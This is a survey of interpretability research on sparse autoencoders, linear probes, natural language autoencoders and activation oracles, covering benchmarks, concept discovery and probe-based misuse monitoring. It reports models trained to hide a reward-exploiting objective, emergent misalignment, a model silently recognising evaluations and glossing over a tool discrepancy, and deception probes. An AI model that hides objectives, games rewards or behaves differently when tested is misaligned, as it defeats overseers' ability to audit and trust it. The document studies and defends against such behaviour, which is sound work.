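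Choosing features this way did not improve steering, where the score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157. The feature that best detects a concept in a text may not be the one that makes a model write about it.

AUROC also doesn't show how well the methods detect rare concepts. The researchers added 3,600 negative examples, so that about 1% of the texts were positive, and measured F1. At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for the difference of means and from 0.765 to 0.281 for SAE features chosen by description. The methods ranked in much the same order, but even the best would have raised many false alarms or missed many real cases.

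### A direction trained for both tasks

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, was the only method based on a single direction that came near finetuning in steering. It learns a direction w for detection and steering together. The detection score of a token with activation hₜ is

sₜ = ReLU(w · hₜ)

During training, the method also changes every activation in the text:

hₜ → hₜ + (average of the k largest scores) × w

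ReFT-r1 then adjusts the direction w to make the positive texts more probable under the changed model, with a penalty on the scores outside the top k. This trains w both to respond to the concept and to push the model towards writing about it. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 in steering, compared with 0.698 for prompting. On the larger model, prompting improved a lot and ReFT-r1 did not.

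In its detection results, the best method depended on the layer. On Gemma-2-9B, ReFT-r1 had the highest AUROC at layer 20 (0.966), but at layer 31 it scored only 0.869, well below the linear probe's 0.942.

Wu and colleagues argue that labelled directions can also compete with SAEs on scale. They released dictionaries of 16,000 concepts for ReFT-r1 and the difference of means. Each generated example cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples per concept would cost under $140 in total. This undermines the argument that labels are too expensive, at least for concepts that a language model can write about on request. But the concepts came from SAE features, so the experiment doesn't show that researchers could do without SAEs when they don't know which concepts to look for. Wu and colleagues say the two approaches can complement each other.

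### SAEBench: probes as part of the measurement

Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench mainly to compare SAEs with each other. They used its eight metrics to evaluate more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One metric, sparse probing, has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in biographies, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. They average each SAE feature's activation over up to 128 tokens and train SAE probes on the one, two or five features whose averages differ most between the classes.

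Every SAE clearly beat a probe restricted to the same number of raw activation entries. That probe scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. OpenAI's early SAE tests had used the same baseline, which is weak because a plain linear probe would use all 2,304 entries. The result supports the claim that SAE features are better units than raw entries for detecting concepts, but it doesn't show whether they are better than a plain linear probe.

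The metric also separated the SAEs poorly, with most scores in a narrow range. The 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study later became a second version of the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found this version to be the most reliable of the metrics tested.

In another SAEBench metric, a linear probe defines the right answer. The metric measures feature absorption, again using the first letters of words. The researchers train a logistic-regression probe for each first letter and treat its direction p, scaled to length 1, as the model's true direction for that letter. On words that the probe classifies correctly, they compare how much the main SAE features for the letter and the other features contribute along p:

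absorption = contribution of other features / (contribution of other features + contribution of main features)

If the main features contribute 3 and the others 6, absorption is 6/9, or about 0.67. A word counts only if the main features contribute less along p than the whole activation does.

This is a reasonable use of a probe, since spelling is easy to label and the probes do well on it. But the metric depends on the assumption that a direction that classifies well is the one the model uses. Marks and Tegmark's steering results call that assumption into question, so some of what the metric counts as absorption could be an error in the probe.

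### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scored methods on whether they find the part of an activation that a model uses. One of its two tracks starts from a guess about the steps a model takes, for example that it works out whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers.

To test a method, the researchers run the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry. They copy the part of the activation that the method picked out into a run on 17 + 25, where the model should carry a one. If that part represents the carried digit and nothing else, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. A method's score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

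The supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a set of orthogonal directions, trained so that swapping the values along them gives the predicted answers as often as possible. For SAE features, principal components and neurons (here, the individual entries of the activation), the researchers train a mask for the same goal to select which ones to swap, so all of these methods get supervision from the same task.

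*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores alongside later entries to the benchmark. The table gives averages over layers, in percent.

| Method | Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2-2B | Carried digit, Gemma-2-2B | Carried digit, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 77 | 31 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 63 | 33 | 47 |
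| Selected SAE features | 64 | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 63 | 52 | 32 | 37 |
| Whole activation | 48 | 44 | 29 | 35 |

DAS was usually best, and SAE features were no better than neurons. Freely learned directions should beat selected neurons, since a direction can combine all the entries of an activation. The SAE result is more surprising, because SAEs are trained to find better units than the raw entries. On addition with Gemma-2-2B, hardly any method beat swapping the whole activation. The model may have had no clean carrying step to find, since it solved only 65% of the addition problems, compared with 96% for Llama-3.1-8B.

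Like a linear probe, DAS learns directions with supervision, but it trains them to change the model's output rather than to read a property. MIB's comparison doesn't include an ordinary probe, and the steering scores in AxBench suggest that one might do badly. MIB's results therefore favor supervised directions over SAE features, but they don't show that probes do better.

In the shared task, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average score for a city's continent from 75% to about 84%, and for its country from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method could find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't represent, and compare this to the old problem of probes that memorise. The simpler of the two new versions did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but Arad and colleagues still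 ask for more controls.

### SynthSAEBench and known features

*SynthSAEBench*, the test on artificial activations with known features, fits its 16,384 feature directions into 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at once. Some features are active more often than others, and most belong to hierarchies in which a narrower feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, a "dog" feature could be active only if "animal" were too.

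This setting is close to ideal for linear probes, which is one reason why their mean F1 of 0.974 was well above the best SAE's 0.88 or so. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength cᵢ, a probe that uses dᵢ itself as its weights gets

dᵢ · x = cᵢ + Σⱼ cⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) + constant

where the sum covers the other active features. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036. Active features have strengths of about 4 to 5, so the interference from 33 others comes to roughly √33 × 4.5 × 0.036, or 0.9, if they are independent. The signal is about five times as large, and a threshold around the middle rarely goes wrong. Training can improve on this by tilting the probe away from features that often cause confusion. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.9999.

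The benchmark includes no fuzzy categories, such as harmful intent, and no concepts that depend on two features, as a disc's colour in Othello depends on whose turn it is. It therefore can't measure how often either property would make a linear probe fail on a real concept.

The scoring favours the probes as well. The researchers trained the probes on labelled activations, holding out a fifth of the 2 million for testing, and chose the best of 499 thresholds for each probe. They counted an SAE feature as active whenever its value was above zero, even if a higher threshold would have removed many false alarms. The probe average also covers the 4,096 most frequent concepts, while the average for an SAE covers its own 4,096 features, each scored against the concept it matches best. The exact size of the gap therefore doesn't mean much.

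SAEs might close some of the gap if they got labels too. Chanin trained SAE probes on the same artificial data and found that, for almost every SAE tested, 16 features were enough to detect a single common concept with over 99% accuracy. Those test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, which makes high accuracy easier to reach than a high F1 on rare concepts. But the result suggests that most of the information is in the SAE's features, spread over several of them.

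The benchmark is more useful for finding out why SAEs fall short. Allowing more features to be active made the SAEs miss fewer real cases but raise more false alarms, so no setting gave a nearly perfect detector. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly. Increasing superposition improved their reconstruction further but made their features worse.

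### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes another reason reconstruction scores can be misleading. In many language models, a few entries of the activation become enormous at certain tokens, so up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations can lie along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest.

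If the direction accounts for a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w₁)

If the dominant direction accounts for 99.9% of the variance (w₁ = 0.999), an SAE that misses a third of the rest still explains 99.97% of the total. The paper reports nearly the same result for SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

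The flaw also affects which features look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. Many different sets of features can add up to the same dominant direction, and each training run produces a different set.

The proposed fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the top 50 features recurred in another run without the fix, and between 73% and 99.5% did with it. The error on the rest of the activation fell by up to 33.9%.

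This made almost no difference to probing. The researchers trained logistic regression on the 20 most informative features for four tasks, covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model. On individual tasks, the change ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.1. The flaw is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between SAE probes and plain probes, although the paper didn't test plain probes.

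The fix did help with changing the model's behaviour. The researchers tried to make a model switch between "is" and "are" by changing five of its top 50 features. With the original SAEs, this never worked on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the corrected ones, it worked 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of the time, respectively. As in AxBench, a change that mattered for control had little effect on detection.

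### What the suites leave out

None of these benchmarks includes an attention probe or an activation explainer, though most explainers are newer than the benchmarks. The real models used to compare detectors are also small. The largest in AxBench has 9 billion parameters, and most SAEBench results are for a model with 2 billion.

These benchmarks mostly test easy concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and Karvonen and colleagues note that labelled concepts are a small part of what a model represents. Labels for deception or harmful intent are vaguer, and a detector for either has to work on text from people trying to evade it. Apart from the hard negatives in AxBench, the detection tasks include little data that differs in kind from the training data. SAEs were supposed to help on such data, but DeepMind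 found that they did worse.

The suites also score detection only on concepts that someone has listed in advance, so they give no credit for discovering new ones.

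## Finding concepts nobody has labelled, 2025 to 2026

A linear probe can detect only concepts that someone has already named and collected examples of. Someone investigating why a model behaves oddly usually has no such examples. If SAEs are mainly useful for such investigations, the detection tests of 2025 did not measure their main use.

### The argument for SAEs as discovery tools

*Position* makes this case by sorting published results into two groups. The first covers detection, steering and unlearning, where a person supplies the concept and SAEs had lost to simple methods. The second covers the successes, where the task was to find the concept. One was finding which concepts in news headlines predict clicks. The other was Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, in which a "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line.

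"Unknown" has a narrow meaning here. A researcher may understand surprise perfectly well as a concept and simply not know that it predicts clicks.

The argument is strongest where it deals with unreliable features. If a feature for protests misses half the headlines about protests, a detector built on it misses them too. For discovery, though, a researcher only needs the feature to get the idea of looking at protests. The researcher can then label the headlines for protests directly and test whether protests predict clicks, without using the feature again.

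The paper drew this distinction after the results were known, so its fit to them is weak evidence. Its five authors had also all written the headline study. The paper explains the detection results by pointing out that SAE features can't contain more information than the activations they come from. But people had expected SAEs to win with scarce or mislabelled data because the features contain less. The distinction also fits AxBench badly, since SAEs did much better at detection there when the researchers used labels to choose features than when they used descriptions, although the concepts were equally well known in both cases.

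The distinction does make a prediction about later work, which is that SAEs should beat simple methods when nobody supplies the concept.

### Generating hypotheses from text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, started from texts that each have a known outcome, such as a restaurant review and its star rating. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding with an off-the-shelf model, and train a small SAE on the embeddings.
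2. Predict the outcome from the SAE features with an L1 penalty, adjusted so that exactly 20 features keep a nonzero weight.
3. Show a language model texts on which each chosen feature is strongly or weakly active, and have it describe the difference. The description is the hypothesis.

The second step is an SAE probe, used here for its list of features instead of its predictions. A plain linear probe on the embeddings might predict the outcome just as well, but it would give one direction with no description.

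Movva and colleagues measure how informative a concept is by its separation score S, the difference between the average outcome with the concept and without it. If headlines that mention surprise beat a rival headline 60% of the time and other headlines do so 44% of the time, S is 0.16. They also prove a bound on how much the description can lose compared with the feature:

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − δ

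δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the shares of texts without the concept and without the active feature)

Suppose a feature has S = 0.30, its description matches it with precision and recall both at 0.9, and the feature and description are each absent from 95% of texts. Then δ is about 0.11, and the description's score is at least 0.19. If precision falls to 0.7, δ rises to about 0.32 and the bound is uninformative. Bad descriptions can therefore ruin discovery as well, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found them in several cases.

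The researchers compared their method with three others. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's neurons. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many still predicted the outcome on new texts, at p < 0.0025, in a regression that included the method's other hypotheses.

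| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

The two methods were much closer in overall prediction. On the speeches, the SAE's combined hypotheses had an AUROC of 0.70, and HypoGeniC's had 0.68. On the reviews, HypoGeniC's explained 78% of the variance in ratings, and the SAE's explained 76%. But HypoGeniC's best hypotheses about the reviews nearly restated the rating, for example that the reviewer was disappointed with the meal, while the SAE's included food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

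The SAE also added to what specialists had found. Researchers had listed 300 phrases that mark Republican or Democratic speeches, and counts of those phrases predicted the party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 SAE hypotheses raised the AUROC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant when the phrase counts were included.

This is the strongest evidence for the discovery argument, because the hypotheses were compared with those from serious competing methods and tested on new data. Clustering did almost as well in one test, though, where the outcome was built from five known topics of Congressional bills. The SAE recovered the topics with an average F1 of 0.67, and BERTopic with 0.65. Each SAE was also trained on embeddings of a single dataset and had only about a thousand features. The result supports SAEs as tools for analysing text, but provides little evidence about whether an SAE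 finds the concepts that a language model itself uses.

Others have applied the approach to text written by or for language models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), from the project Smith and Nanda supervised, compares models' answers and finds, for example, that Grok 4 asks users for clarification much more often than GPT-5. *Position* describes how Movva and others used SAE features to study the human ratings used to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step so that researchers can control for variables they already know about.

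### The hidden-objective audit

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for discovering a hidden objective inside a language model. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. A reward model imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train chatbots. The researchers first trained Haiku on synthetic documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as scoring any recipe higher if it includes chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide its objective. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just 47 habits.

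Four teams that knew none of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | What worked | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature for flaws in reward models | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE features, and writing the start of the model's replies | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data | Writing the start of the model's replies, then keyword search | 10 |
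| 4 | Conversation only | Nothing | Over 70 |

The fastest solution took one person 90 minutes. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which features were active. One of those features led them to the synthetic documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data provided.

Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary embedding-similarity search using the same sentence would have retrieved the same documents. On some other prompts, only SAEs found the documents. So SAEs had some advantage over search, but four teams of different sizes are too few to measure it. Team 4 had neither SAEs nor training data, so its failure mostly shows how much the data helped.

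According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a follow-up by Bricken and others with automated auditors found that an SAE helped only if its own training data included the synthetic documents. This made the data look even more important, and the SAE may have worked mainly as a convenient way to search those documents.

### Features behind broad misalignment

OpenAI researchers used SAEs to investigate why finetuning a model on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared SAE features in GPT-4o before and after such finetuning. The feature that controlled the behaviour most strongly was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering with it could produce or reduce the misalignment.

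Nobody had to guess in advance that a persona was involved, so this is a discovery in the sense used in *Position*. But the researchers already had two models that differed in a known way, and subtracting their average activations would also give a direction to test for steering. The SAE mainly contributed a feature that people could interpret by reading the texts that activate it.

### How natural language autoencoders work

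The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary text, so it isn't limited to a fixed dictionary as an SAE is. Both of its parts start as copies of the model under study, and it works as follows:

1. The researchers take an activation h from a middle or late layer and rescale it to a fixed length.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token. It writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, without seeing the text that produced h.
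3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation. It outputs a guess ĥ at the original activation.
4. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations that lead to a low error more likely.

If both vectors have length 1, the error equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2, and two unrelated vectors at right angles give 2.

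This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started training from plain copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. With this training alone, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning roughly doubled that. The method needs no labels for particular concepts, but it starts from another model's guesses about what activations contain.

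The researchers also tested whether the two copies were communicating in a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French barely worsened the reconstruction, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. False details remained common in the explanations throughout training. General themes were more often right than specific names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared at only one.

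### Findings in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began and described the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples with a prompt translated into English and a reply still in the original language. A search for mismatched languages might also have found these examples, but the explanations gave the researchers a specific reason to look.

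In another case, the model used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features affect an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran, and it influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. SAEs were useful here for confirming a hypothesis that came from the explanations.

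The most important finding was that the model sometimes showed signs of recognising a test without saying so in writing. The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of each reply and flagged the reply if any explanation indicated that the model had recognised a test. Anthropic reports that this method flagged 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark and 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, but under 1% of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

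Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents its situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven tests. They also steered the model using the difference between its activations on two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. Steering towards testing raised the measure on all six tests in that experiment, and steering away lowered it.

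These checks are weaker than they look. Adding a "testing" direction to activations and then finding mentions of testing in their descriptions shows that the verbalizer can read that direction, not that the direction was active in the unmodified model. More realistic prompts also contain fewer phrases typical of benchmarks, and the verbalizer may be responding to those phrases.

The researchers built the steering vector the same way as a difference-of-means probe, but did not report using it or any other probe as a detector. They acknowledged that linear probes might also detect this awareness. Running one on the same transcripts would have shown whether the explanations add anything once someone knows what to look for.

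### The audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the hidden-objective audit, with a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent as the auditor. The agent succeeded if its report traced the odd behaviour to known flaws in reward models. The researchers trained both the SAE and the natural language autoencoder on general text without the synthetic documents. When the agent had no access to the audited model's training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% with the other tools, according to Anthropic. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for flaws in reward models.

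This is the clearest case so far of a newer tool finding something that simpler ones missed. It also counts against the prediction in *Position*, because the concept was unknown and the SAE still failed.

The verbalizer, however, began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the knowledge about reward models. It may have partly reproduced that knowledge instead of reading it from the activations, which would still help an auditor but would be a less general skill. The result also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer produced no mention of reward models. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, search worked well by itself and adding the autoencoder did not help.

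Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. They fed the verbalizer the difference between a finetuned model's activations and those of the original model. For most models trained to conceal a secret word, the explanations included the word. On models that narrow finetuning had made broadly misaligned, the method beat a baseline that used only the models' outputs, but it did worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

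### What activation oracles leave out

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation, so its user needs at least a rough idea of what to ask. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda titled a March 2026 forum post "Current activation oracles are hard to use". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble with oracles they trained themselves. Rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%, and the oracles gave confident but invented answers. The team found these answers harder to spot than false details in unprompted explanations, because a question already hints at what a plausible answer would be. Their simple training recipe probably made both problems worse.

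An oracle can also fail to report information that is clearly present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then asked oracles to name the word from the activations. Surprisingly, an oracle trained on activations from a particular model was the worst at reading that model.

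| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

These results are for models trained only on the hinting task. Models trained to refuse questions about the word were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller.

Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations of the finetuned models. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that activations from the same models appeared in both training and test data, so the probes may have recognised each model instead of its word. But a probe could also detect the word inside the oracle while the oracle failed to name it. The oracle had apparently learned to ignore something constant throughout its training. An auditor who relied on the oracle's answer would wrongly conclude that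 the concept was absent. A probe would be a good check if the auditor already suspected the right word.

### Retrieval and probes as a discovery tool

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, questioned whether trained tools find anything that a search through stored activations would not. Their method, HARP, uses a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with its surrounding text. To describe a new activation, a language-model agent does the following:

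1. It retrieves the most similar activations and reads their texts.
2. It guesses a common theme, such as music.
3. It averages the matching activations, or subtracts the mean of contrasting ones, to get a direction for that theme.
4. It removes this direction from the activation and searches again with what remains.

The third step builds a difference-of-means probe, and the fourth applies the projection that erasure methods use. The agent supplies the names and examples that a person would normally provide for a probe. This undermines the claim that probes are useless for unknown concepts, since a simple search can suggest what to probe for.

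Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with the SAE and the oracle on passages from Congressional bills and Wikipedia. They used each method to identify a passage's five main concepts from its average activation. A language model scored how much of the passage's content those concepts covered, and HARP's coverage was 1.9 times the SAE's and 1.6 times the oracle's. The table gives results on other tasks.

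| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Naming a model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding which gender a model assumes its user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The oracle did better than HARP on secret words, although the paper's abstract claims a win on eliciting secrets. HARP reached 73% on that task with a single search, so much of what the oracle does there may be retrieval.

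Two choices made the SAE look worse. For detection, the researchers used the SAE feature whose description matched the concept, which AxBench had shown to be a poor way to choose a feature. And HARP at first did badly on the bills because its database contained few legal texts, so the researchers added some. HARP can use new texts without retraining, which is a real advantage, but neither of the other methods got extra legal data. HARP is limited to concepts that it can represent with a few directions. The comparison doesn't include natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether retrieval could match their results in the audit.

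### A clear score for discovery

AUROC works well for detection because every example has a known answer, but in discovery nobody has a complete list of right answers. An AUROC calculated only from a method's own findings isn't very useful, because it ignores what the method missed. If a model has ten hidden habits and a method reports one real habit and one false one, with more confidence in the real one, its AUROC on that list would be 1.0 even though it missed nine habits.

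Movva and colleagues' count of significant hypotheses is a better measure, because they fixed the number of hypotheses and tested each one on new data. Random guessing should produce almost no significant hypotheses, so the baseline is close to zero. But the method requires a measurable outcome, such as clicks, and a statistically significant hypothesis can still be trivial.

For hidden behaviour in models, the closest equivalent is the share of audits an investigator wins with the tool, minus the share the same investigator wins without it. The people who trained the model know the answer, but the investigator doesn't. In the audit without training data, the natural language autoencoder scored roughly 10 percentage points by this measure, but one model with one objective is a small sample. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours,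 such as hidden loyalties, and an agent whose tools can be switched on and off. Anthropic has also run a blind audit of three models that it trained to sabotage its own work.

Such a score should also count wrong suggestions. The rule for winning the repeated audit rewarded reports for naming the right cause, but a tool that suggests 20 wrong causes along the way takes up a lot of an investigator's time. A fairer measure would be the number of confirmed findings from a fixed number of checks, with embedding search and HARP among the baselines.

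Planted behaviours are unavoidably limited to what someone has already thought of. They may also be easier to find than behaviour that emerges from ordinary training, because the hidden objective relied on invented flaws in reward models, which a small set of training documents stated outright. Claude's language switching arose naturally from mistranslated training data, but the researchers could confirm this explanation only because they found the data.

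## Probes in deployed monitoring, 2025 to 2026

A company that monitors a chatbot for misuse needs a detector more than a discovery tool, because it already knows what it wants to find. The detector must use little enough compute to run on every conversation and rarely raise a false alarm. By early 2026, Google had put probes into public versions of Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying them to flag possible misuse in real time. The probes companies tested for this purpose mostly differ from the plain linear probe in how they combine tokens and layers.

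### The cost of checking every conversation

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads each conversation and judges whether it is harmful. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that screening the inputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. A monitor as capable as the model it screens could double the cost.

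A probe adds almost no computation, because the monitored model already computes its activations to reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activation values per layer for each token. A linear probe that reads every layer does one multiplication and one addition per value, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). Monitoring with a separate language model of 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

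An SAE probe takes more compute than a plain one because the SAE's encoder has to run too. With activations of the same size and a dictionary of 16,000 features, the full encoder takes about 130 million operations per token at a single layer. That is still far less than running a second language model would take, but the SAE probe would have to detect more than a plain probe to justify the extra compute.

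### Three studies from 2025

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can detect when a model is being deceptive. Tillman and Mossing describe the probes' performance as strong and often better than that of methods that see only the model's text, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). The deception study also included sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes, which generalised less well to new kinds of data than probes on raw activations, as Goodfire notes in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Google DeepMind got the same result with harmful requests a month after the deception study.

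*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The test data came from six other datasets, most of them written by people. The best probes on Llama-3.3-70B had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets. They performed about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or finetuned for the task, and used about a millionth of the compute.

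A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most high-stakes conversations when false alarms must be rare. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of low-stakes conversations caused a false alarm, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. A 1% rate still means 10,000 false alarms per million low-stakes conversations. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone if every alarm affected a user.

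The researchers also compared six ways of combining tokens. An attention probe did best on the development data, but its lead over a plain average was small. Reading only the last token worked badly throughout, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data the probe would see in use improved the probe noticeably, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted language model. The researchers didn't give the finetuned language models the same extra data, so comparing them with the probe favours the probe.

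Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes. People who checked samples of the labels mostly agreed with them.

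In the third study, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained detectors for requests for help with biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of which came from people who had tried to break an earlier system. They compared probes on a large model with separate classifiers built from smaller models of the Claude 3 Sonnet family.

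| Detector | Approximate cost, % of the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1 | Below the smallest classifier (0.6% of the cost) |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1 | Between the classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on a question added at the end | 3 | Between the classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25 | Similar to the classifier costing 25% |

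The compute figures for the retrained layer and the two probes that need the least compute are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Performance means the detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to the low rates that matter in use. The moving average and the added question later became common ways to improve a probe. The human attackers had targeted a different system, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against people trying to fool them specifically.

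### Asking the model first

A plain probe can use only what the model happened to compute while reading a text. Tillman and Mossing, of OpenAI, tried to make the model compute something more useful, with a method they call prompted probing:

1. Put the text to be checked into a new prompt, followed by a question such as whether it contains violence.
2. Run the model on this prompt, but don't let it answer.
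3. Train an ordinary linear probe on the activation at the last token, where the model is about to say yes or no.

One test used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. With few labelled examples, prompted probes did better than plain probes on the last token, but the gap shrank as examples were added. With enough examples, every kind of probe could beat asking the model directly, and the difference was largest for wrong factual answers. The activations seem to contain evidence that an answer is wrong even when the model would label it correct.

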